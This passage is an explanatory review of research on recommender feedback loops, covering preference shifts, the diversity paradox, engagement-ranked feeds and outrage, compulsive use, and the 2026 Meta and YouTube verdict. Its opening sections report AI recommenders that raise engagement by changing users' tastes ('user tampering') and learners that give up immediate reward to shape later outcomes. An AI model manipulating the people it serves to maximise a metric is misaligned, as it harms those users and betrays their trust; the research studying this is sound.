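A one-step system, which maximises only tonight's expected clicks, compares 60% with 50% and shows a documentary. It faces the same comparison every evening, so it never shows a rant. A system that maximises clicks over ten evenings shows only rants:

| Evenings so far | Expected clicks, documentaries only | Expected clicks, rants only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
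| 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The rants get fewer clicks than the documentaries at first, the same number on the third evening and more from the fourth. By the end, the person clicks on nine rants in ten and two documentaries in ten. If their taste had not changed, the ten rants would have got 5 clicks, compared with 6 for documentaries. The system that planned further ahead got more clicks because it changed the standard by which the person judged its recommendations.

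A one-step system can have the same effect by accident. If the viewer started with a 60% chance of clicking on a rant and a 50% chance of clicking on a documentary, the system would show a rant on the first evening and every evening after that. The viewer's taste would narrow just as much, even though the system gave no weight to future clicks.

Carroll and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more elaborate simulation. Their long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for a one-step system. When they scored the same recommendations by the users' initial preferences, the long-horizon system got −0.08 and the one-step system got 1.99. Both systems made the simulated users' tastes more alike, but the long-horizon system had a much stronger effect. Penalising unwanted shifts in taste during training raised the long-horizon system's score on initial preferences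 to 6.21 but reduced its engagement by about 30%.

The researchers had designed the simulation so that people with certain tastes were easier to please, which created an incentive for the recommender to move users towards those tastes. The simulation shows that this incentive can operate, but not that it does so on YouTube. Carroll and colleagues cite 2021 work by Evans and Kasirzadeh, who call this kind of influence "user tampering". Carroll and colleagues also note that long-horizon training is becoming more common, with published work from YouTube and Meta, but that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate users' preferences in practice.

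One proposal is to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before a company releases it. Engineers would train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model would infer how those users' preferences had changed, then simulate how they would respond to the new recommender. The engineers would also simulate a recommender that picks items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The method has to assume how preferences lead to choices, because the records contain only the choices.

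A simpler precaution would be to train only one-step systems, but Krueger and colleagues show that this is harder than it sounds. In one of their tests, a program could make a choice that gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. A one-step learner should take the half point, and ordinary training usually produced programs that did. When the researchers again added an outer layer that copied the most successful programs, many learned to give up the half point to avoid the later loss. Rotating the programs between copies of the environment, so that each inherited the results of another's choices, largely fixed the problem in this simple test, but it did not work well in the researchers' simulated news recommender.

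The YouTube studies provide little evidence for or against this theory. To detect a gradual change in taste, researchers would have to follow people for months or years while randomly varying how their recommender worked.

### The diversity paradox

Recommenders may also make each person's choices more varied while making the population's choices less varied, a combination researchers call the diversity paradox. For example, ten listeners might each play two artists that none of the others play, making 20 artists in all. If a recommender then introduces all ten to the same four popular artists and they stop playing their old ones, each person listens to twice as many artists as before, but the group's total falls from 20 to four.

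Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, reproduced the paradox in simulated online shopping. The same group's *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026) extended the work to music and reached a more complicated result. Both papers rely on simulation, though they start from real data. The 2026 paper used the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The researchers then simulated two years of choices under eight recommendation algorithms, retraining each one every month. They varied the adoption rate, the probability that a person picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently.

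At the end of the two years, simulated people who relied more on recommendations generally spread their choices more evenly across the things they bought or played. The effect was mild for Amazon and strong for Last.fm. But total demand among the Amazon shoppers became more concentrated. The Gini coefficient, which measures this concentration, is 0 when every item is equally popular and approaches 1 when a few items account for almost all demand. Under one algorithm, it rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. Under three algorithms, the overlap between different shoppers' purchases more than doubled. Last.fm listeners became at most about 15% more alike.

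Barlacchi and colleagues followed the simulated people month by month and found that individual variety fell at every adoption rate. They conclude that the apparent gain in variety is an illusion, and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes. Their results don't fully support that explanation, because variety fell at a similar pace at every rate, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. Much of the decline may therefore come from how the researchers modelled independent choice, since 40% of the options in that model came from things the person had often chosen before.

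The measure of individual variety is also awkward because it covers only the items a person has already tried. Someone who has played two artists ten times each has a Gini coefficient of 0, the most varied score possible. If they then play a third artist once, their score rises to 0.29, which counts as less varied even though they have tried something new.

Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite field studies in which recommendations broadened individual choices while concentrating overall sales, and others in which they made individual listening less varied.

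## Social media feeds and hostile political posts

Social media feeds may reinforce hostile political posting and the hostility behind it. Most people on YouTube only watch, but many people on Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) also post, so a ranking algorithm can affect what people say as well as what they see. The suspected feedback loop has three steps. People who get likes and shares for an angry post write more angry posts. The algorithm ranks posts higher if they attract engagement, such as likes, replies and shares, so it shows the angry ones to more people, who add more likes. Those readers become more hostile to the other side, and some start posting too.

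The evidence for these steps is uneven. Likes can teach people to express outrage, but the effect in real tweets looks small. Ranking by engagement seems to bring more anger into people's feeds. The main experiments disagree on whether these angrier feeds change anyone's politics.

### Likes and the next angry post

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and the rest about the forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked United Airlines plane. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They then tested whether the likes and shares a person's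 outraged tweets received one day predicted how much outrage that person expressed the next.

People expressed slightly more outrage after their outraged tweets received more likes and shares. When that feedback doubled, say from five likes and shares to ten, their outrage rose by 2–3% on their next day of tweeting. For someone who posts one outraged tweet a day, that would mean one extra every five to seven weeks. The estimate controlled for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had, their outrage over the previous week and the feedback on their other tweets. Brady and colleagues argue that such a small effect could matter across a whole network, or for politicians, whose likes can increase much more than twofold.

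Records like these cannot prove that the likes caused the outrage. If a scandal gets worse from Tuesday to Wednesday, it may raise both the likes on Tuesday's angry tweets and the number of angry tweets on Wednesday. The result held after the researchers adjusted for events on particular days, but other explanations remained possible, so they also ran two experiments with 120 participants each.

Participants scrolled through a mock Twitter feed of 12 tweets. Then, in each of 30 rounds, they chose either an outraged or a neutral tweet to post, with an incentive to collect as many likes as they could. In the first experiment, outraged tweets got more likes on average, and participants chose them more and more often. Those whose mock feed had been three-quarters outraged chose outrage in the first round by odds of about five to one, before they had received any likes. They had learned what was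 normal from the feed, and the likes then had less effect on them than on participants who had read a neutral feed.

In the second experiment, participants who got more likes for neutral tweets learned to post neutral tweets, so likes seem to reinforce whatever kind of post gets them. If likes make a whole site angrier, it must be because angry posts get more of them. The participants were trying to win likes with ready-made tweets, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far people chase approval under their own names. Brady and colleagues also measured people's posts but not their feelings, and someone can learn to write angrier posts without becoming angrier.

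Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, modelled how often people post. They adapted a theory of how quickly animals press a lever for rewards. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means going without likes. A simple formula with this shape gives the cost of waiting a time τ before the next post:

cost(τ) = C/τ + R·τ

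Here C is how much the person minds the effort, and R is their average rate of likes. The best wait between posts is τ = √(C/R), so someone whose likes start arriving four times as fast should wait half as long. In the model, people adjust their wait by trial and error rather than by calculation, depending on whether each post brought more or fewer likes than they had come to expect.

Lindström and colleagues fitted their model to posts by 2,039 Instagram users and by 2,127 members of forums about fashion and gardening. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the model explained when they posted better than one in which likes made no difference. Instagram users waited about 18%, or eight hours, less between posts when their estimated rate of likes was high. In an experiment, 176 people shared memes for 25 minutes. They waited about 11% longer between posts when each post brought 0–9 likes than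 when it brought 10–19. They could post whenever they wanted, so the result is better evidence than Brady and colleagues' experiments that likes affect people who have not set out to maximise them. However, it does not show whether likes also make people's posts angrier.

Withdrawing approval may not reverse the behaviour it reinforced. Brady and colleagues found that unusually high feedback predicted more outrage in both groups of Twitter users, while unusually low feedback predicted less outrage only in the Kavanaugh group. They suggest that people notice a like more easily than the absence of one. Lindström and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people whose posts received negative ratings later wrote worse posts.

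### Facebook's points for comments and reactions

Facebook is the best-documented case of a company changing what its ranking rewards. In January 2018 it announced that it would rank posts higher if they were likely to start conversations, especially between friends and family. Facebook's *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) gave as examples a friend asking for travel tips and a news article that prompts a lot of discussion. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would make time on Facebook more valuable, even if people spent less of it there.

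The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents that showed a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. To measure what it called "meaningful social interactions", Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. It then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

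Without the multipliers, a photo of a dog that gets 100 likes scores 100 points. A post attacking immigrants that gets 20 likes, 20 angry-face reactions and 10 long comments scores 20 + 100 + 300 = 420, with half as many interactions. The score did not depend on whether the commenters were enjoying themselves. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook valued emoji reactions above likes because choosing one took an extra step, and a separate report in 2019 found that the angry reaction dominated many pages.

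In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was spreading furthest. One example was a list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the new algorithm. Polish parties also described a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that these got the most engagement and "you use what works".

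This is unusually direct evidence that a ranking system changed what people posted. The learners were professionals who read their statistics and adjusted their strategy, so their response could be much larger than the 2–3% in Brady and colleagues' data. But the parties had an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own tone, and BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. There was also no comparison group. For example, Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% rise in the percentage of insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but those months followed violent clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain the rise.

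The documents also show that an effect can be unforeseen at first and accepted later. Facebook may not have expected angrier politics in January 2018, but its data scientists were soon describing it in memos. They found that false content spread less when Facebook gave less weight to how far a post was likely to travel through chains of reshares. Facebook made that change for civic and health information in spring 2020. When the team proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to tests but did not want to launch the change if it would reduce engagement by much, according to an April 2020 memo by the team's leader.

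In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, its vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with this. A spokesman added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair point about polarisation in general, but it doesn't address the Polish party's claim about its own posts.

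### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

Researchers outside Facebook have had to infer the effects of ranking from the posts people see. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by politicians and news organisations. Posts about the opposing political side were more likely to be shared than posts about the author's own side. Words referring to the other side were associated with nearly five times as large an increase in shares as negative emotional words were. But such figures mix the effects of the algorithm with readers' own choices, since someone who follows mostly angry commentators will see mostly angry posts however the site ranks them.

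*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) separated the two by comparing each person's algorithmic feed with a chronological one. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

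Tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and left participants feeling slightly worse about their political opponents. The comparison held constant whom people followed, so their choice of accounts cannot explain the difference. Over the years, though, the algorithm may have influenced that choice by showing people accounts to follow. If so, it also affected the chronological tweets, and the comparison could understate its total effect.

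The researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological political tweets (by 0.18 standard deviations). Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Lerman's theory of functional misalignment predicts this mismatch between engagement and stated wishes, but it appeared only for political tweets.

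Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Participants apparently objected more to hostility aimed at them than to hostility in general. A version that chose the less hostile tweet when a reader wanted two equally avoided much of this problem. The test had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so it couldn't show what a platform could achieve by choosing from all its tweets.

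*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users said they held. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. Replies may explain part of this mismatch, since people mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with but often replied to things they disagreed with.

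Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but X's algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from other responses. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Suppose a Democrat likes fourteen posts by friends and replies to one by a Republican senator, calling it a disgrace. If the system gives that reply enough weight, the senator's posts will move up the feed and the user will see more posts that anger them.

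The study was observational, so it could not test that loop directly. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, described much the same loop in response to the study, saying the company had known that angry replies to posts were causing people to see more posts of that kind. It had since given predicted replies to friends' posts fifteen times more weight, which Bier said had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

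The open design of Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, let researchers test their own feed algorithms instead of only auditing an existing one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or a feed that demoted toxic posts and people who posted constantly. Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it.

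The angrier Bluesky feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. The experiment therefore did not show the feedback loop, which is notable because participants in Brady and colleagues' study had picked up outrage just by reading it. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that engagement ranking in a simulated network led people to overestimate how normal moral and emotional political posts were, and that this overestimation was associated with stronger intentions to write them. The Bluesky participants' intentions may have changed without a change in their behaviour, or two months may have been too short.

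Another limitation of the Bluesky experiment is that it changed what participants read but not how widely Bluesky showed their posts to others, so their angry posts did not earn more likes than before. A full test would have to control the audience's feeds as well. Even so, participants with the engagement feed came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party. After the election, those with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed, which is some evidence that a calmer feed need not be duller.

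### Removing the algorithm or the hostile posts

To test whether ranked feeds change attitudes, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. One outcome they measured was affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Milli and colleagues report that the study, published in 2023, found no significant effect on affective polarisation between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Related experiments on reshared posts and like-minded sources also found no detectable effect on political attitudes.

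Critics later objected that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation. Users who kept the ranked feed may therefore have seen less misinformation than usual, which would make the algorithm look less harmful than it normally was. This is a serious problem if the study is used to judge Facebook in ordinary times. It matters less for the narrower finding that removing the algorithm Facebook used that autumn did not change users' opinions.

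Milli and colleagues raise the broader limitation that changing one person's feed doesn't change anyone else's. If Facebook's ranking had already led a Polish party to make 80% of its posts negative, a chronological feed would show its followers those same posts in a different order. An experiment on individual users can't detect an effect that reaches both the treatment and control groups through what politicians and publishers choose to write.

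In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the ranking of hostile political posts. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile, and these made up an average of 10.6% of what participants saw.

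After three days with a normal feed, one group spent a week with hostile political posts pushed far down, while another saw extra hostile posts from its own side. Each group had a control group with an unaltered feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Pushing hostile posts down raised ratings by 2.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and adding more lowered them by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). Republicans and Democrats responded similarly.

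Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years' worth of the rise in American partisan hostility. This may make the effect sound more durable than the evidence allows, because they measured it only the day after the experiment ended. The intervals also include effects close to zero. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys within the feed but not in the survey afterwards, so they probably faded quickly. Still, the effects were similar in size and opposite in direction, which makes it less likely that either was due to chance.

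The result is the best evidence that reading hostile posts makes people colder towards the other party. It does not show that X's algorithm makes them colder than a chronological feed would, because every participant had a version of the algorithm's feed. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking might therefore amplify hostility partly by amplifying politics in general. This is hard to reconcile with the analysis of 2.7 million posts, which found that posts mentioning the other side were shared more, though it covered only posts from politicians and news organisations.

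Pushing hostile posts down the feed had no measurable effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted. The repost rate was 0.74% with the normal feed and 0.46% with the hostile posts pushed down, a drop that could easily have been due to chance. A larger study might find that the change hurts X's business, but this one gives little reason to expect much harm.

### Turning the algorithm on

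In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that the Meta researchers had tested the wrong change, because removing an algorithm may come too late if it has already influenced someone. In summer 2023, X still let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one showing accounts they followed, so Gauthier's team could test the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off without the company's help. They paid participants to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

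For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved their opinions to the right. They gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, took a more favourable view of the Kremlin's position on Ukraine, and were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The table gives three of the results:

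| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Because people were randomly assigned, the first two columns can be compared with each other, as can the last two. Comparing one pair with the other is riskier because people had chosen their original feeds. Still, people who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with almost the same views of Ukraine's president as its existing users.

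Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. For example, a user whose chronological feed contains posts from 50 accounts might switch to the algorithmic feed, see posts by conservative activists she has never heard of, and follow two of them. If she later switches back, her chronological feed will contain posts from 52 accounts, including the two activists she found through the algorithm.

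The data fit this account. Switching the algorithm on made people more likely to follow conservative activists, with no comparable increase for liberal accounts. The researchers also checked what the chronological feed would have shown each group. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change whom they followed.

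This could explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where the researchers only switched the algorithm off. It also fits experiments in which people left Facebook altogether. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced polarisation, perhaps because deactivating an account removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. But no one in the X study switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the persistence is inferred from two different groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, though the groups may have differed in ways the surveys did not measure, such as a desire for control.

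Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected affective polarisation or party loyalty. The combined estimate for switching it on was precise and close to zero, at −0.004 standard deviations. The algorithm changed what people thought about Ukraine and Trump's legal troubles without making them measurably colder towards the other party.

That does not necessarily contradict Piccardi and colleagues. Their experiment targeted hostile posts, while X's algorithm changed many things at once. It showed more entertainment and more posts from political activists, and cut news organisations' share of the feed from 26.7% to 11.3%. These other changes could have diluted or offset any effect of extra hostility. The later experiment also took place during a presidential campaign, when political posts may provoke stronger feelings.

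### Whether a shift to the right is reinforcement

The X study shows that a feed algorithm can change people's opinions, but it is less clear that the algorithm strengthened a tendency they already had. The average participant moved right, and Democrats' views hardly changed. If the algorithm had amplified each person's existing politics, Democrats should have moved left and Republicans right.

The algorithm's selection of posts helps to explain the direction. Among political posts, the conservative share rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents. The tilt may predate Elon Musk's purchase of the company. In Twitter's own experiment with about two million users, its algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). Ranking by engagement could produce such a tilt without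 anyone intending it, for example if conservative posts attracted more replies. A deliberate choice by the company could also produce it, and outsiders cannot distinguish the two by comparing feeds.

There is also some evidence for reinforcement. The change in opinions came mainly from Republicans and Independents, even though the conservative share of political posts rose by more percentage points for Democrats. The increase in people calling the Trump investigations unacceptable also seemed to come mostly from Trump's more loyal supporters. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small for reliable comparisons between parties. If the pattern is real, the algorithm determined the direction of the change, but whether readers responded depended on their existing views.

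The clearest feedback loop in the study comes from following accounts. A user sees a post by a conservative activist, likes it enough to follow the account, and then sees more such posts in either feed. The user chooses to follow the account, and the later posts may strengthen the view that led to that choice. But the user might never have come across the activist without the algorithm, so the algorithm may have partly introduced the tendency that these posts strengthen.

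## Compulsive use and the trial of Meta and YouTube

Social media and video apps may reinforce the habit of using them, whatever people watch or post there. This is a concern when use becomes compulsive, continuing even though the person would rather stop. Heavy use is not a harm in itself, since someone may spend three hours a day on YouTube and be glad of it. Economists have good evidence that many adults use these apps more than they want to. They know much less about how far the apps' design is responsible, but in March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used their platforms compulsively as a child.

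### How a habit becomes use that people regret

A habit forms when a reward follows an action so often that the setting begins to trigger the action. Someone waiting for a bus opens a video app, sees something funny and feels less bored. A few weeks later, she opens the app whenever she waits for a bus, without deciding to. The habit does her no harm if she closes the app when the bus comes.

Some common features make it harder to stop watching. The end of a video or page gives viewers a moment to decide whether to continue. Autoplay removes that moment by starting the next video, so viewers have to act to stop. Endless scrolling does the same by removing the bottom of the page. A recommender trained on engagement then fills the feed with whatever each viewer is most likely to keep watching, and it learns just as readily from viewing that kept them up too late as from viewing they enjoyed.

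Critics often compare feeds to slot machines, because animals rewarded unpredictably keep responding long after the rewards stop. The comparison is imperfect because a recommender's makers want users to like every video, unlike a slot machine's owner, who wants most plays to lose.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a well-meaning company could produce a feed that people regret. They imagine a platform that wants only to make its users happy but has to judge this from their engagement. They model a user with two sides, one that acts on impulse and one that weighs the app against other uses of the time, rather than assuming, as economists usually do, that people's choices reveal what they want. If the impulsive side makes many of the choices, the platform will learn mostly about impulses.

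A simplified example shows the consequence. Suppose a woman opens an app for one video, which is worth 4 points more to her than whatever else she would be doing. Each further video is worth 1 point less than the alternative, so on reflection she would stop after the first. But after every video there is a probability p that impulse carries her on to the next one. She will watch 1/(1 − p) videos on average:

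| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Average videos watched | Average value of the session |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −5 |

A platform that tested the three versions would see engagement rise from 2 to 10 and conclude that she liked the last one best. Above 0.8, she would be better off never opening the app. If she realises this and deletes it, her viewing falls from about five videos a session to none. In the full model of Kleinberg and colleagues, long sessions can also do people little good, and changes can steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit.

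Engagement can also rise because the videos get better. If each further video were worth 1 point more than the alternative, watching ten would be a good way to spend the evening, and the viewing log would look the same. The platform therefore needs other evidence, such as what people say they want to see. When researchers asked Twitter users this, the answers conflicted with the algorithm's choices only for political tweets, so impulses and considered wishes may differ a lot for some material and hardly at all for the rest.

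### How much use comes from self-control problems

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much people overuse their phones by their own standards. In 2020 they tracked about 2,000 American adults' use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour by which members reduced their use over about three weeks. Separately, they gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily time limits.

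The payments tested for habit. In the economists' model, the strength of a habit changes from one period to the next as

S(t + 1) = ρ · (S(t) + x(t))

Here S is the strength of the habit, x is how much the person uses the apps in a period, and ρ is the fraction that carries over. If ρ is 0.5, someone who uses 2 units every period settles at a habit strength of 2. If she stops completely for one period, she begins the next with a strength of 1, so she will find it easier to use less even after the payments end. Consistent with this, participants who were offered payments used the apps 56 minutes less a day while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the three weeks afterwards and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

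People can be happy with a habit, so the economists needed the time limits to test for self-control problems. Participants were not paid to set limits, and those content with their use had no reason to set one that would stop them. Access to the limit-setting tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants also seemed to give little thought to how today's use would affect tomorrow's, and they were only partly aware of their own lack of self-control. Allcott and colleagues fitted their model to all these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two and a half hours a day on the apps, that would be about 47 minutes. According to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, a summary of the study from Stanford's SIEPR, participants also reported being less likely to lose sleep or use their phones to procrastinate.

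The response to the limits is strong evidence that many people want to use these apps less than they do. The 31% figure is less certain because it depends on the model. The participants were also volunteers aged 18 to 64 in the first year of the pandemic, so the study provides little evidence about children. The economists did not change autoplay, scrolling or recommendations for anyone, and one of the six kinds of app was the web browser, which people can overuse without any feed. The study therefore measures how much people overuse their phones, but not how much of the overuse comes from an AI system.

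To measure that, a platform would have to give randomly chosen users a version without autoplay, or with a different recommender, and ask them months later whether they were happy with their use. The Chinese sleep experiment came closest, but nobody asked the viewers whether they regretted staying up. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) attributes about a third of use to addiction, but it relies on the same 2020 experiment, so it does not independently confirm the estimate.

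The meaning of "addiction" is disputed. Economists use the word for a combination of habit and weak self-control, which would cover someone who regularly scrolls for twenty minutes longer than she meant to. Clinicians usually reserve it for people who cannot control a behaviour even when it seriously damages their health, work or relationships. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder, and the American psychiatric manual includes gambling disorder, but neither lists social media addiction.

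The lack of a diagnosis does not prove that nobody has the condition, since the WHO added gaming disorder to its list only in the latest edition. The economists' finding that self-control problems cause a third of all use does not mean that a third of users are addicts. The same total could come from most users each wasting a little time or from a few wasting a great deal.

### What the jury decided

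The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20 at the time of the trial. She had started using YouTube at six. She joined Instagram at nine according to AP and at 11 according to NPR, both below the minimum age of 13. She testified that as a child she was on social media "all day long", withdrew from friends and family, and used to run to the bathroom at school to check how many likes her posts had. She said she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, while comparing herself with others and editing her selfies with beauty filters.

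Her lawyers argued that Meta and Google had deliberately designed Instagram and YouTube to be addictive and knew they were harming young people. They blamed endless feeds, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), an NPR report, describes some of the internal Meta documents they showed the jury. According to one, to win with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps.

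Mark Zuckerberg told the jury that Meta had always made young users' safety a priority. If people were not having a good experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" Kleinberg and colleagues reject the assumption that continued use reflects a good experience, since people may keep using something on impulse that, on reflection, they would choose to give up. The assumption may be particularly unreliable when the user is 11 years old.

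The companies had better arguments about Kaley herself. Her medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and Meta said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it was closer to television than to social media. Its data showed that Kaley had watched YouTube Shorts, the part of the site with an endless feed, for an average of about one minute a day since Shorts launched in 2020. That figure weakens the claim that endless scrolling on YouTube harmed her, although it does not cover autoplay or her use of the site in earlier years.

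Kaley's lawyers had to prove that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, Huamani and Ortutay's AP report of the verdict. They did not have to prove that the platforms were the only or main cause. On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation over nine days, the jury decided that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies.

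The jury awarded $3 million to compensate Kaley and another $3 million to punish the companies. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, or about $4.2 million and $1.8 million of the total. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

The verdict concerns one person and adds little to the scientific evidence. The jurors considered the design or operation of each platform as a whole, so their answers do not separate the effect of recommendations from that of notifications or filters. They also could not know how Kaley would have fared without the apps. Unlike a researcher, a court cannot leave such a question open when the evidence is limited.

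### Liability for a harm that nobody aimed at

The companies plainly wanted people to use their apps for longer, but this does not mean they wanted anyone to become depressed. American law can hold a company liable for causing depression without proof that it intended to, and the jury made three findings that do so on different grounds.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A company can be negligent about a danger it never noticed if a reasonable company would have noticed it and acted on it. Liability for failure to warn depends on what the company knew, or should have known, about a danger that users would not recognise for themselves. The jury found that Meta and YouTube actually knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be, when a minor used them, and that they did not give adequate warning.

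The jury's last finding, that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", made punitive damages possible. It required clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for negligence. Under California law, malice includes both intent to harm and despicable conduct carried out in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the finding does not establish that anyone at Meta or YouTube wanted to harm children.

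Suppose a company adds autoplay to increase viewing time. If it never considers that some children might be unable to stop watching, it may be negligent. If its researchers then report that this is happening and the company tells nobody, it may also be liable for failing to warn. If executives read the report, understand the danger and keep autoplay on for children because turning it off would cost the company revenue, a jury might find malice. The company's aim is the same in all three cases, which differ only in what it knew and how it responded. The law does not settle whether the company is also morally to blame for a side effect it foresaw.

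### Section 230 and free speech

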